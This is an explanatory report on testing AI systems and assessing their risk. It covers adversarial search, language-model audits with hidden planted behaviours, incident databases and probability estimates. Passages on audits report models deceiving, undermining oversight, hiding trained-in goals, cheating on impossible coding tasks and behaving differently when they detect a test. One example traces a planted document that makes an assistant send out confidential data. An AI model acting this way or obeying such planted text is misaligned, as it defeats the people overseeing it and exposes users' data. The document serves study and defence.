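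Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They counted a failure whenever two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search found such near-collisions in 18 of 100 simulated two-aircraft encounters. In a separate comparison, random simulation given the same computing time as the search found none.

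In several of the failures, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded to the first instruction. The pilot then followed an instruction to climb while already below the other aircraft. With three aircraft, the search found near-collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. In some of these, each aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two, and all three got the same instruction, so they never moved apart vertically. The developers already knew about this fault and were working on it.

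The starting positions and the search both favoured failure, so the 18 percent figure is not an estimate of the danger in real flight. Lee and colleagues judged many of the sequences extremely unlikely in practice. In separate searches, they also found 28 flight paths in which ACAS X failed but the older system it was to replace did not, and 39 in which only the older system failed. This agrees with other simulations in which ACAS X was safer overall.

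In driving tests, a search that rewards every collision will find many that the tested car could not have avoided. *Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts a crash as valid only if the other car kept a safe distance when it began its manoeuvre. The researchers first trained a simulated driver to provoke valid crashes, then ran a second search that replayed the driver's moves from different starting positions, lanes and speeds. This found 60 to 70 percent more valid failures than the trained driver alone. It produced roughly 200 distinct failures for each of two driving programs, which the researchers grouped into about 12 patterns, few enough for an engineer to review.

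The count depends heavily on the definition of a safe distance. Humeniuk and colleagues allow the tested car 0.2 seconds to react and add a minimum gap of 5 metres. When both cars are in the same lane at 25 metres per second (90 kilometres an hour) and can brake equally hard, their formula gives

25 × 0.2 + 5 = 10 metres.

If a car 10 metres ahead brakes hard and the tested car hits it, the crash counts against the tested car. That may be fair for a computer that reacts in a fifth of a second. But with a reaction time of one second, the safe distance would be 30 metres, and some of the crashes counted as valid failures would no longer count.

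Engineers in industry have doubts about such scenarios too. In *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of driving tests, practitioners found the scenarios from a different search method hard to interpret. They warned that a search aimed only at breaking rules, such as speed limits, may produce unrealistic traffic, and asked for more constraints to keep the scenarios plausible.

### Red teaming and automated audits

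Testers of language models search over situations described in words. In red teaming, they act as adversaries and try to get the model to do something harmful. Skilled testers are expensive and can try only a limited number of approaches, so developers increasingly use other models as testers. One widely used tool is Petri, which the AI company Anthropic released in 2025. In Petri, an auditor model receives a short instruction, invents a scenario, and plays the users and software tools that the tested model deals with. A judge model then scores the transcript for the behaviour being tested.

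Anthropic first tried Petri on 14 leading models, using 111 starting instructions. The audits drew out deception, cooperation with people who wanted to misuse the model, and attempts to undermine oversight. The results show that the models could behave in these ways, but not how much the audits missed, because nobody has a complete list of a real model's faults.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, avoided this problem by planting the faults. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country or excessive deference to users, and trained them not to admit it. An auditing agent then questioned each model and submitted ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

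| What the agent could use | Share of runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation and transcripts from Petri's standard scenarios | 30.9% |
| Conversation and the best extra tool, which generates many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |

Even with the best tool, the agent missed the behaviour in two runs out of five, although it knew there was something to find and had ten guesses. The Petri transcripts lowered the average but helped with some behaviours. With them, the agent spotted excessive deference in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, while its success on a behaviour concerning animal welfare fell from 60 runs to 37. Sheshadri and colleagues attribute this to the standard scenarios, which mostly involve high-stakes opportunities for sabotage.

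Success also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The best tool worked in more than 80 percent of runs on models that had learned the behaviour from written descriptions, but it gave little advantage on models that had learned it from example conversations and had the stronger training in concealment. The auditing agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by current standards, so a stronger one might do better. But naturally occurring faults may be harder to find than planted ones.

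Small changes to an audit can greatly alter its result. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, used Petri to test whether coding agents cheat when a task is impossible, scoring them from 1 (no cheating) to 10. When they gave the auditor a real codebase as inspiration, to make its scenarios more realistic, the average score for one pair of auditor and tested model fell from 4.8 to 1.3. When they gave the auditor records of the tested model's behaviour on a related benchmark, the score for one pair rose from 1.7 to 6.1. A developer who had used only the codebase could have concluded that the model hardly ever cheats.

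Slater and colleagues got much the same rise by giving the auditor only the benchmark's one-paragraph abstract, which suggests that the auditor benefited mainly from a clearer idea of what to look for rather than from the records. The effect disappeared when they described the same behaviour differently, and neither the records nor the abstract had a consistent effect for the two other behaviours they tested.

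An auditor that depends on such hints will be weakest where nobody has foreseen the danger. In *OpenAI-HuggingFace*, Slocum, Palan and colleagues (2026) found that standard tests did not cover most of the behaviours behind a security breach by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. They also found that auditing agents could reproduce these behaviours from a description, though one case required a great deal of computing.

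### What a clean result leaves open

One confirmed failure is enough to prove that a system can fail, but a search that finds none may have missed some. Lee and colleagues say that in the 82 two-aircraft encounters where they found no near-collision, either none was possible from those starting positions or the search missed it. Formal verification, which checks every possible case mathematically, can rule failures out, but it becomes impractical for large systems unless engineers simplify them first, and the proof then holds only for the simplified version.

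A search is also limited to what its simulator contains. If the hospital's simulator had doors that opened for the robot but never for an approaching bed, it could run for years without producing the collision in the doorway. Humeniuk and colleagues used a two-dimensional highway with two lanes and one other car, so their search could not reveal how their driving programs would respond to a pedestrian or a blocked view.

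Simplification can also make a system look worse than it is. The aircraft simulator left out the early traffic alerts that make pilots aware of nearby aircraft, so it probably exaggerated the danger from sudden manoeuvres. It also assumed noise-free sensors and pilots who always obeyed after a fixed delay, which could hide failures that begin with a bad reading or a disobedient pilot. Engineers therefore have to check the important assumptions against real equipment and real behaviour, because adding a safety margin to the results can't correct for errors in both directions.

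Unlike aircraft, language models may recognise a test and behave differently in it. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass every audit and still cause harm in use. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures to make its test scenarios more realistic, along with 70 new starting scenarios. Anthropic's later version can test a model inside the software that surrounds it in actual use.

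It is hard to tell how well such measures work. In Slater and colleagues' audits, judge models mostly rated the scenarios above 7 out of 10 for realism and rarely saw signs that the tested model had recognised a test. But the judges' agreement on realism was very weak (at most 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), partly because nearly all the ratings fell in a narrow band. A scenario that convinces a judge may also not convince the tested model, and a model can recognise a test without saying so. Anthropic itself calls evaluations like Petri "only proxies for real-world misalignment". Running more audits of the same kind would not solve this, because each could contain the same clues. Some failures will therefore appear only in use.

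## Incident records and monitoring after deployment

When an AI system fails in use, a journalist, a court or the operator may describe what happened. Researchers collect these accounts in incident databases, partly to find dangerous contexts that hazard analysis and testing missed. The databases are good evidence that a kind of harm can happen, but much weaker evidence of how often it does.

### Three collections

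The AI Incident Database is a nonprofit collection of harms and near harms. Its editors work from news reports and public submissions and number each incident. The numbers had reached 1,828 by mid-November 2026.

Researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have coded more than 200 of the older entries in detail, with two people classifying each one independently. An entry meets their definition of AI harm only if there is a direct link between the harm and the behaviour of an AI system. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* give these counts for the largest sectors:

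| Sector | All coded entries | Entries that meet CSET's definition of AI harm |
|---|---|---|
| Information and communication | 82 | 59 |
| Arts, entertainment and recreation | 35 | 19 |
| Transport and storage | 28 | 21 |
| Wholesale and retail trade | 20 | 13 |
| Law enforcement | 16 | 14 |
| Education | 15 | 6 |
| Health and social work | 15 | 7 |
| Public administration | 13 | 9 |

Entertainment ranks above transport in the first column and below it in the second, so even the order of sectors depends on the definition of harm. Neither column accounts for severity, so an offensive picture counts as much as a death.

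*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) sorts the 148 entries added between May and July 2026 by theme. The largest groups were scams and impersonation (27) and political influence (25), followed by errors in legal and other formal records (19) and errors by robots, vehicles and other physical systems (18). Another 11 concerned chatbots and personal harm, such as suicide or violence. Atherton warns against treating these numbers as rates, because they partly reflect what the editors chose to research. For example, 13 of the entry titles mention Kosovo, where Atherton had noticed faked election videos and then searched for earlier cases.

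The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which is automated and much larger, with about 19,500 entries on December 1, 2026. According to the *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service groups articles into events, and language models sort the events into incidents (which caused harm), hazards (which plausibly could) and unrelated news. The models also add details such as the country, the industry and the people affected.

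The total overstates the number of separate events. Articles published more than four days after an event are likely to become new entries, and two OECD entries from October 2026 describe the same leak of data on 146 loan agents in South Korea. The monitor also counts warnings. When SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, said that superintelligent AI could become "super dangerous", the software logged a hazard and listed death as the type of harm.

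MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* concentrates on severity. It uses a language model to read the reports in the AI Incident Database and rate ten types of harm, such as physical injury and financial loss, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently rated ten incidents on the same scale. Their agreement on severity was only 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The experts then agreed on final ratings, and several models matched these at least as well as the experts had initially matched each other. The experts' initial agreement was so low that matching it is weak evidence of accuracy, which suggests that a difference of one level between two incidents means little.

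### How AI use leads to harm

In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) used the AI Incident Database to study how harm comes about after a system is released. Hoffmann identified six mechanisms from incidents coded by CSET. Because those incidents were not a random sample, Hoffmann then checked the mechanisms against 200 randomly chosen entries.

| Mechanism | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
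| Harm by design | The developer builds a system to do harm | Apps that make fake nude pictures of real people |
| Misuse | A user turns a system to harm against the developer's wishes | Hackers writing fraudulent emails with ChatGPT |
| Attack | An attacker makes the system misbehave | Prompts that get round a chatbot's safeguards |
| AI failure | The system makes errors, breaks down or is biased | Arkansas software that miscalculated home-care hours for more than 19 percent of recipients |
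| Failure of human oversight | The people in charge fail to catch or overrule errors | British visas cancelled after a flawed voice check |
| Integration harm | A working system has bad effects on the setting around it | A gunfire detector that slowed Chicago's emergency response |

A voice check meant to catch people who had paid someone else to take their English test flagged 97 percent of recordings over three years, a rate that should have alerted anyone looking at the totals. Two members of staff had to agree to invalidate a result, but reviewers still invalidated more than half of the flagged tests, and the British government began deporting people. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) found a similar lapse behind Uber's fatal test-car crash in 2018, where managers could review their drivers' behaviour but rarely did.

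In Chicago, the gunshot detector sent police out about 70 times a day. This made officers slower to reach ordinary emergency calls and less likely to make an arrest when they did. Testing how well the detector recognised gunshots would not have revealed this harm, because it came from the use of officers' time.

AI failure was the most common mechanism in the random sample and played a role in 89 of the 200 incidents. The reports on another 48 did not identify the system, so Hoffmann could not tell whether someone had misused an ordinary model or built a harmful one.

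Hoffmann also concludes that the risk of harm correlates only weakly with a model's capabilities, and that rules based on computing power therefore miss much of the danger. The incidents show that simple, single-purpose systems can cause serious harm. But they can't establish a weak correlation without data on how many systems of each kind were in use, since simple systems may appear often because there are so many of them.

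### Companion chatbots

Companion chatbots play a friend, a partner or a fictional character. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of conversations on one such service, Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October, alleging that its product had made him dependent and had failed to protect him. The earlier death of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old in Colorado who had also used the service, drew attention only later. She died in November 2023, and her family sued in September 2025.

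Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chats in November 2025. In January 2026, it and its partner Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and several others, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused her son's death. Futurism reported in October 2026 that Character.AI had announced its bankruptcy on October 12.

The danger extends to chatbots not sold as companions. TechRound mentions Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide. According to his parents' lawsuit against OpenAI, he started using ChatGPT for schoolwork and later confided in it about his suicidal thoughts.

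The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, after the deaths of Peralta and Setzer but before either lawsuit. The Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. Companionship is not one of them, so the high-risk requirements don't apply to a product just because it offers companionship. Makers of companion chatbots must still tell users that they are talking to a machine, and the Act bans systems that exploit a person's age in ways likely to cause significant harm.

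The gaps in the Act's categories extend well beyond companionship. MIT classifies 26 percent of the incidents in the AI Incident Database as high-risk under the Act and another 5 percent as prohibited, which leaves more than two-thirds outside both categories. These figures are rough, because the two experts in MIT's test agreed only moderately on the legal category (a score of 0.56). Many of the remaining incidents are frauds, which a list of product uses is unlikely to cover.

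Some officials saw the danger of companion apps early. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered the maker of Replika, another companion app, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. The danger was therefore closer to what Wisakanto and colleagues call an "unknown known" than to an unprecedented one.

Incident databases give poor early warning of harms that build up slowly. Hoffmann lists the effect of AI companions on human relationships among harms that rarely appear as single incidents. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, likewise reports that its sources probably under-count dependence and other gradual harms. None of its incidents includes a child's own account. Entries can also arrive late. Character.AI's chatbots reportedly exposed an 11-year-old to sexual,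 violent and self-harm content in June 2024, and the AI Incident Database added the case about two years later.

### Why the counts mislead

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six stages between a harm and a database entry. The harm must be detectable, someone must recognise AI's part in it, and a record must survive. The record must then reach someone who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's scope.

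The losses at each stage multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fatal robotaxi crash has a 90 percent chance of getting through each stage, and a teenager's growing dependence on a chatbot has a 60 percent chance. The chances of getting through all six are

0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53 and 0.6⁶ ≈ 0.05.

The database would then contain about half of the crashes but only one in twenty cases of dependence.

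Press coverage affects several of these stages. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 incidents with companies' financial disclosures, warns that incident databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies. Coverage also distorts incident trends. Booth (2026) reported in *TIME* that entries in the AI Incident Database grew by 50 percent a year from 2022 to 2024. But incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, by the OECD's count.

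Neither trend shows whether AI became more dangerous, because news stories don't measure how much AI is used. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that public interest in AI leads to more reports, while familiarity makes each incident less newsworthy. It says under-reporting is probably by far the larger effect. Company disclosures have a different bias, since a firm that invests more in detecting abuse will find more of it.

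Suppose that an incident database lists ten people injured by delivery robots in hospitals and ten in warehouses. If the hospital robots made one million trips and the warehouse robots made 100 million, the injury rate per trip was 100 times higher in hospitals.

### Near misses

A near miss is a failure that could have caused harm but did not. Near misses are useful because they are much more common than injuries. Suppose the hospital robot enters a doorway at the wrong moment once in 1,000 passes, and one such error in 50 ends in a collision. The likelihood of a collision on any one pass is

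1/1,000 × 1/50 = 1/50,000.

After 20,000 passes, the operator should expect about 20 errors but only 0.4 collisions. Someone who counted only collisions would probably still think the doorway was safe.

*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends this kind of split between the rate of failures and the chance that a failure causes harm. It describes the private records of organisations that use AI as the most direct source for both numbers. The AI Incident Database accepts near misses, but these seldom make the news, as when a robot stops just short of a patient. Public reports about AI agents also leave out evidence that investigators need. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) cites an agent's written reasoning and browser history, which may contain sensitive information, as examples.

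Since 1976, pilots, controllers and mechanics in the United States have been able to report near misses confidentially to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the aviation regulator. NASA has no power to punish them, and it removes names before sharing what it learns. The regulator generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. *Quantifying Automation Risk* describes the equivalent systems in healthcare AI and content moderation as less standardised.

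Even aviation's records are incomplete. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) cites interviews with pilots operating in Greece who held back reports for fear of blame, stigma and damage to their careers. It also cites evidence that voluntary reporting changes after accidents, so the number of reports may partly reflect how worried people are. Confidential reporting is therefore better for discovering how things go wrong than for estimating how often. An automatic log of every doorway pass would give a better estimate of frequency, because it doesn't depend on anyone choosing to report.

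### Changing a context's rank

A ranking of settings made before release is a forecast, and operators can decide in advance what evidence would change it. That evidence could include a death or serious injury, or several minor incidents with the same cause that would each look unimportant alone. Some events, such as a developer losing control of a system, justify a review even if nobody is hurt. A hospital that uses a mobile robot, for example, might halve its speed after three doorway errors in a week and close its route after any collision.

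An incident at one organisation can also prompt checks at another. Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton (2026), in *Matching Incidents to Use Cases*, propose linking past incidents to current deployments where someone can still act on the risk. In March 2026, for example, a delivery robot in Chicago reportedly crashed into a bus shelter after failing to detect the glass. A hospital with glass doors could test whether its own robot detects them before anyone is injured.

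Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must monitor it after sale and report serious incidents, which include deaths and serious harm to health. The general deadline is 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, or 10 days for a death. Providers of general-purpose models that the Act classes as posing a systemic risk have a separate duty to report.

A use that is missing from the high-risk list does not generate the mandatory reports that could help justify adding it, so regulators depend on journalists and lawsuits for evidence, as they did with companion chatbots. The European Commission can add uses to the list only within the eight existing areas, so adding companionship would probably require new legislation.

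If the evidence is serious enough, the operator can restrict or withdraw a system, and regulators can order a recall, as they do with medical devices. Character.AI restricted use by under-18s two years after the first known death. Withdrawal can be much faster when one body controls the service. In November 2026, the Japanese city of Toyooka suspended a driverless bus on its first day after it hit a stone wall. No one was injured, and investigators did not yet know the cause.

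Lowering a setting's priority needs stronger evidence than raising it. One confirmed death can reveal a danger, whereas a year without reports may only mean that nobody was recording incidents. Even a good log is much less useful once the system changes. If the hospital installs a new vision model, the 20,000 logged passes were made with the old one, and the new model may fail at doors where the old one was reliable. The AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification of a high-risk system, but it exempts changes that the provider planned and had assessed in the initial assessment.

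A new use can change the risk without any change to the software. Under the Act, a company that gives an existing system a new, high-risk purpose takes on the provider's duties. That rule works when a company deliberately repurposes a system, such as using a general chatbot to screen job applicants, but it does not help when a teenager who has been asking about homework begins to ask about suicide. To account for that kind of change, the provider must either monitor conversations, which reduces users' privacy, or assume from the start that some users will treat the product as a confidant.

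## Estimating how severe and how likely a failure is

An operator with a good log can estimate how likely a failure is, but first has to decide how to express that likelihood, such as per use, per person or per year. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, compare the problem to a weather forecast. A 40 percent chance of rain could mean that some rain falls on 40 percent of such days, or that rain will fall for 40 percent of the day, in which case some rain is almost certain. The AI Act's definition of risk includes the probability of harm but doesn't specify how to express it.

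### Per use or per year

Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice once in a million uses, and people use it ten million times a year. The chance of a year without a failure is

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^10,000,000 ≈ e^−10 ≈ 0.00005

so the chance of at least one failure is 1 − e^−10, or about 99.995 percent. Now suppose a diagnostic tool in a specialist clinic fails once in 1,000 uses, but the clinic uses it only 100 times a year. It has about a 10 percent chance of failing at least once in a year. The tool is 1,000 times more dangerous per use, but the chatbot will fail about ten times a year and the tool about once in ten years.

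Both units are legitimate. A patient deciding whether to rely on the tool needs the figure per use, while a regulator deciding where to send inspectors needs the yearly total. But a company could choose whichever unit makes its product look safer. Gasiola and colleagues call this "risk hacking" and worry about it because the Act leaves much of the assessment to the companies that build and use the systems. They recommend asking for estimates under several interpretations.

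### What a clean record proves

Another form of risk hacking is to treat a harm that nobody has observed as having a probability of zero. If the estimate is simply failures divided by uses, a company can get a zero by collecting very little data. A better approach is to ask how high the true rate could be, given the clean record. If each use fails with probability p, the chance of n independent uses without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5 percent gives

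(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

Under the rule of three, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate after n independent trials without a failure is about 3/n. A company with less data gets a higher bound, so it isn't rewarded for not looking for failures.

If the hospital robot completes 20,000 doorway passes without a collision, the bound is 3/20,000, or about 1 in 6,700. Under the invented near-miss rates used earlier, the true likelihood of a collision was 1 in 50,000. So the clean record can't rule out a likelihood seven times the true one.

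The numbers are much larger for deaths on the road. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) starts from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars are no worse than human drivers, a fleet would have to drive at least 275 million miles or so without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. Measuring the death rate to within 20 percent would require observing about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are much more common, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars injure people no more often than human drivers do.

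Google's test cars had driven only about 1.3 million miles at the time. Waymo, the successor to that project, reports that its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026, with 95 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had. This is strong evidence about serious crashes in general, but it doesn't settle the death rate, because the category combines deaths with much more common injuries. According to Quartz (2026), analysts caution that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance, so the result may not apply to other roads.

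Data from a single city can be enough to show a reduction in crashes with injuries but too little to show one in the most severe crashes. In Atlanta, Waymo (2026) found a statistically significant 86 percent reduction in crashes with injuries over 5.4 million miles. Human drivers would be expected to have only about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries over that distance, so driverless cars that were exactly as dangerous would still have about a 30 percent chance (e^−1.2) of having none.

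Aviation regulators expect catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, a rate too low to demonstrate by testing alone. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, calculate that testing one copy of the system for long enough would take about 115,000 years. Their rule of thumb is that a system that has run for n hours without a failure has roughly even odds of running for another n. Engineers can justify a longer prediction by also examining the design. If that leaves them 95 percent confident that the system has no faults, n hours of testing without a failure make another 10n likely.

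Developers who understand a system's design well enough can release a small fleet and use its failure-free record to justify a larger one, although early users bear more of the risk. Bloomfield and Rushby consider that level of understanding infeasible for machine learning, so AI developers mostly can't use this approach and need ways to learn more from each test.

### Importance sampling

One way is to make dangerous conditions common in a simulator and then correct for having done so. This is importance sampling. If p(x) is how often scenario x occurs in reality and q(x) is how often the simulator produces it, each failure counts as p(x)/q(x) of a failure. The estimated likelihood over N runs is

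(1/N) × Σ p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ), summed over the runs that end in failure.

Suppose the hospital robot collides only when a bed is approaching the same door, which happens on 1 pass in 10,000, and that it hits the bed in 1 such case out of 50. The true likelihood is 1 in 500,000, so engineers would need about 50 million ordinary runs to see 100 collisions. If they put a bed in half the runs, they would see about 100 collisions in only 10,000 runs. Each collision then counts as (1/10,000)/(1/2) = 1/5,000 of a failure, and the estimate is

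(100 × 1/5,000)/10,000 = 1/500,000.

This method needs far fewer simulations, but its estimate is accurate only if the engineers know how often beds approach. If beds approach ten times as often as they assumed, the estimate is ten times too low, and running more simulations won't reveal the mistake. The method also does little to help estimate the risk of a failure that the engineers did not think to make common in the simulations, such as a collision with a glass door.

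*Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (2025) proposes to address the first problem, for AI that acts in the physical world, with a precise model of the operating environment. It argues that sampling from such a model is less vulnerable to experts' biases than asking experts for probabilities. That seems right where there are plenty of recordings, as on city streets. But the model must also get rare combinations of events right, and recordings seldom contain those.

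### Extrapolating from the worst cases

Developers may test a language model on a few thousand queries and then release it to users who send billions a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the risk of failures at that larger scale from how close the test queries came to causing one.

A model can answer the same query differently each time. If a query draws a harmful answer in 3 attempts out of 1,000, its "elicitation probability" is 0.003, although a test that asked once would almost certainly record it as safe. Jones and colleagues found that the highest elicitation probabilities grow in a regular way as the number of queries rises. If Q(n) is the level that only one query in n exceeds, then approximately

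−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

where C and k are constants that the researchers fit to the ten highest results in the test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the worst of 100 queries succeeds 1 time in 100 million and the worst of 1,000 succeeds 1 time in 10,000. The number of zeros has halved, from eight to four. If the pattern holds, it halves again with every tenfold increase, so the worst of 10,000 queries should succeed 1 time in 100 and the worst of 100,000 should succeed 1 time in 10. A developer who had tested 1,000 queries and seen no harmful answer would have good reason to worry.

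The main experiment concerned instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the test queries. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they falsely reassure developers. The average error was about fiftyfold on a logarithmic scale, so some forecasts must have been very far off.

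The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. That may hold for ordinary users whose past queries the developer can sample, but attackers change their approach when one fails. The experiments also covered deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test, and forecasting for billions of queries would require extrapolating much further. The worst query is only part of the danger. Jones and colleagues found that the chance of at least one harmful answer can be high even when each query is unlikely to produce one, as with the chatbot that fails once in a million uses.

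### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

Some harms depend on what people and institutions do after an AI system fails, so testing the system alone cannot measure them. Probabilistic risk assessment handles such cases by breaking a disaster into steps and estimating each one. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the approach to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study. Its analysts combined fault trees with event trees, which start from an event such as a loss of coolant and branch according to whether each safety system works.

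Since a neural network has no separate components to analyse in this way, Wisakanto and colleagues divide up the system's characteristics instead. Their framework has four categories of "aspects":

- capabilities, such as planning
- domain knowledge, such as biochemistry
- affordances, meaning what the system can reach or use, such as an internet connection
- impact domains, the parts of the world where harm occurs, such as public health

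For each aspect of a system, assessors imagine the highest level plausible for that system, keep the other aspects fixed, and ask what harm could result. They consider harm from competence, such as an AI system inventing an effective new scam, as well as harm from mistakes. Then they trace how the aspect could lead to the harm, working forwards from the system or backwards from the harm.

One of their examples is an assistant that answers questions from a company's stored documents. An attacker plants a document containing hidden instructions, the assistant later retrieves it while answering a routine question, and it sends confidential data to an outsider. Suppose that in a given year there is a 1 in 10 chance that someone plants such a document, a 3 in 10 chance that the filter then misses it, and a 1 in 10 chance that the assistant then obeys it. The likelihood is

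0.1 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.003, or 3 in 1,000.

The assessors would record only that this probability is in the band from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. Each band covers a factor of ten, down to 1 in 100 million. The lowest band starts at 1 in a trillion, so a one-in-a-billion event has no band. Assessors must also state the period, such as one year or five, which avoids the confusion over units.

Tests can help estimate how likely each step leading to a failure is. If red-teamers get past a filter 30 percent of the time, that supports an estimate of 3 in 10, though real attackers may be more or less skilled. Without tests, assessors rely on judgement. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that experts may give too much weight to a recent, well-publicised failure.

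*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) tries a cheaper source of estimates, a language model that plays several experts and averages their answers. Its checks include whether the estimates move in the right direction when attackers become more capable. This check is useful, but estimates can pass it and still all be ten times too high. If one model plays all the experts, they may also share its mistakes.

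When assessors disagree, Wisakanto and colleagues have them compare their reasons and then keep the highest estimate that they can still justify. This guards against complacency, but larger teams will tend to produce higher estimates. The published tool was an early version in its first user tests, so there was no evidence yet on whether two teams would place the same system in the same bands.

Jackson and colleagues call the framework "robust and defensible", but Wisakanto is one of them, so their assessment is not independent. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models asks developers to use state-of-the-art risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues report no consensus on what the state of the art is. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), the code accepts both numerical and verbal estimates.

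### Deaths, money and rights

Wisakanto and colleagues rate severity on six levels. Their table includes geopolitical, environmental and social effects, but deaths and money show the scale most clearly.

| Level | Deaths (at least) | Damage (at least) | One of the examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Marginal but non-trivial | 1 | $10 million | A bad multi-car crash |
| 2. Tragic | 20 | $200 million | A plane crash |
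| 3. Severe | 700 | $7 billion | Hurricane Katrina |
| 4. Devastating | 40,000 | $40 billion | The Iraq War |
| 5. Extreme | 3.5 million | $35 trillion | The Second World War |
| 6. Globally catastrophic | 500 million | $400 trillion | A third world war |

The steps between severity levels widen from twentyfold at the bottom to about 143-fold at the top, because the designers expect harm to spread faster as it grows. Disagreeing by one severity level can therefore matter far more than disagreeing by one likelihood band. The scale suits threats to whole societies but is too coarse for a hospital choosing between robots, since a patient's broken hip falls below the lowest level and one death counts the same as 19.

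Putting deaths and dollars in the same row also implies a dollar value per death. That value is $10 million at most levels but $1 million at level 4, which may be an error. The table certainly has an error in its job-loss thresholds, where "extreme" losses start at 15,000 people and the less serious "devastating" ones at 12 million. An assessor who converts one kind of harm into another should check the rate the table implies.

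Money is least suitable as a measure of severity when the harm is to people's rights. While preparing the AI Act, the European Commission said it could not express the impact on fundamental rights in money. Courts sometimes do so, and Gasiola and colleagues cite a case in which an EU court awarded one person €400 for an unlawful transfer of personal data. At that rate, a leak affecting a million people would cost €400 million and reach level 2, the same level as a plane crash. Few people would accept without an argument that the two belong at the same level.

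Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking violations of rights by seriousness, as judges do when they weigh one right against another. Ranking avoids putting an arbitrary price on each violation, but it can't show whether a thousand minor breaches of privacy are worse than one wrongful arrest.

Measuring severity by money or rank leaves out whether the damage can be undone. A wrongly stopped benefit payment and a permanent injury might cost the same in compensation, but the agency can restore the payment. Reversibility also affects which safeguards make sense. Bloomfield and Rushby accept some learning from failure where people can recover from it, but not where the harm is irreversible or society could not tolerate a single failure. It therefore seems better to record reversibility separately than to fold it into a single severity score.

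### When copies fail together

Adding up risks across many sites is simple only if the sites fail independently, and sites that use the same model may not. Suppose 100 hospitals each have a 1 percent chance a year of a serious robot failure. If the failures are independent, the hospitals should expect one a year in total, and the chance that ten or more hospitals have one in the same year is below 1 in 10 million. If all the robots run the same vision model and the danger is a flawed update, all 100 hospitals could instead have a 1 percent chance each year of failing together. The average is still one failure a year, but a region can send patients elsewhere when one hospital is disrupted, and it can't when every hospital has the same problem.

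Shared models also weaken the rule of three. If each of the 100 hospitals logs 3,000 clean passes in March, the combined 300,000 passes seem to put the failure rate below 1 in 100,000. But none of them would test for a flaw that appears only at the change of year, as in Arnold and Toner's fictional ambulance scenario, and adding more hospitals in March would not help.

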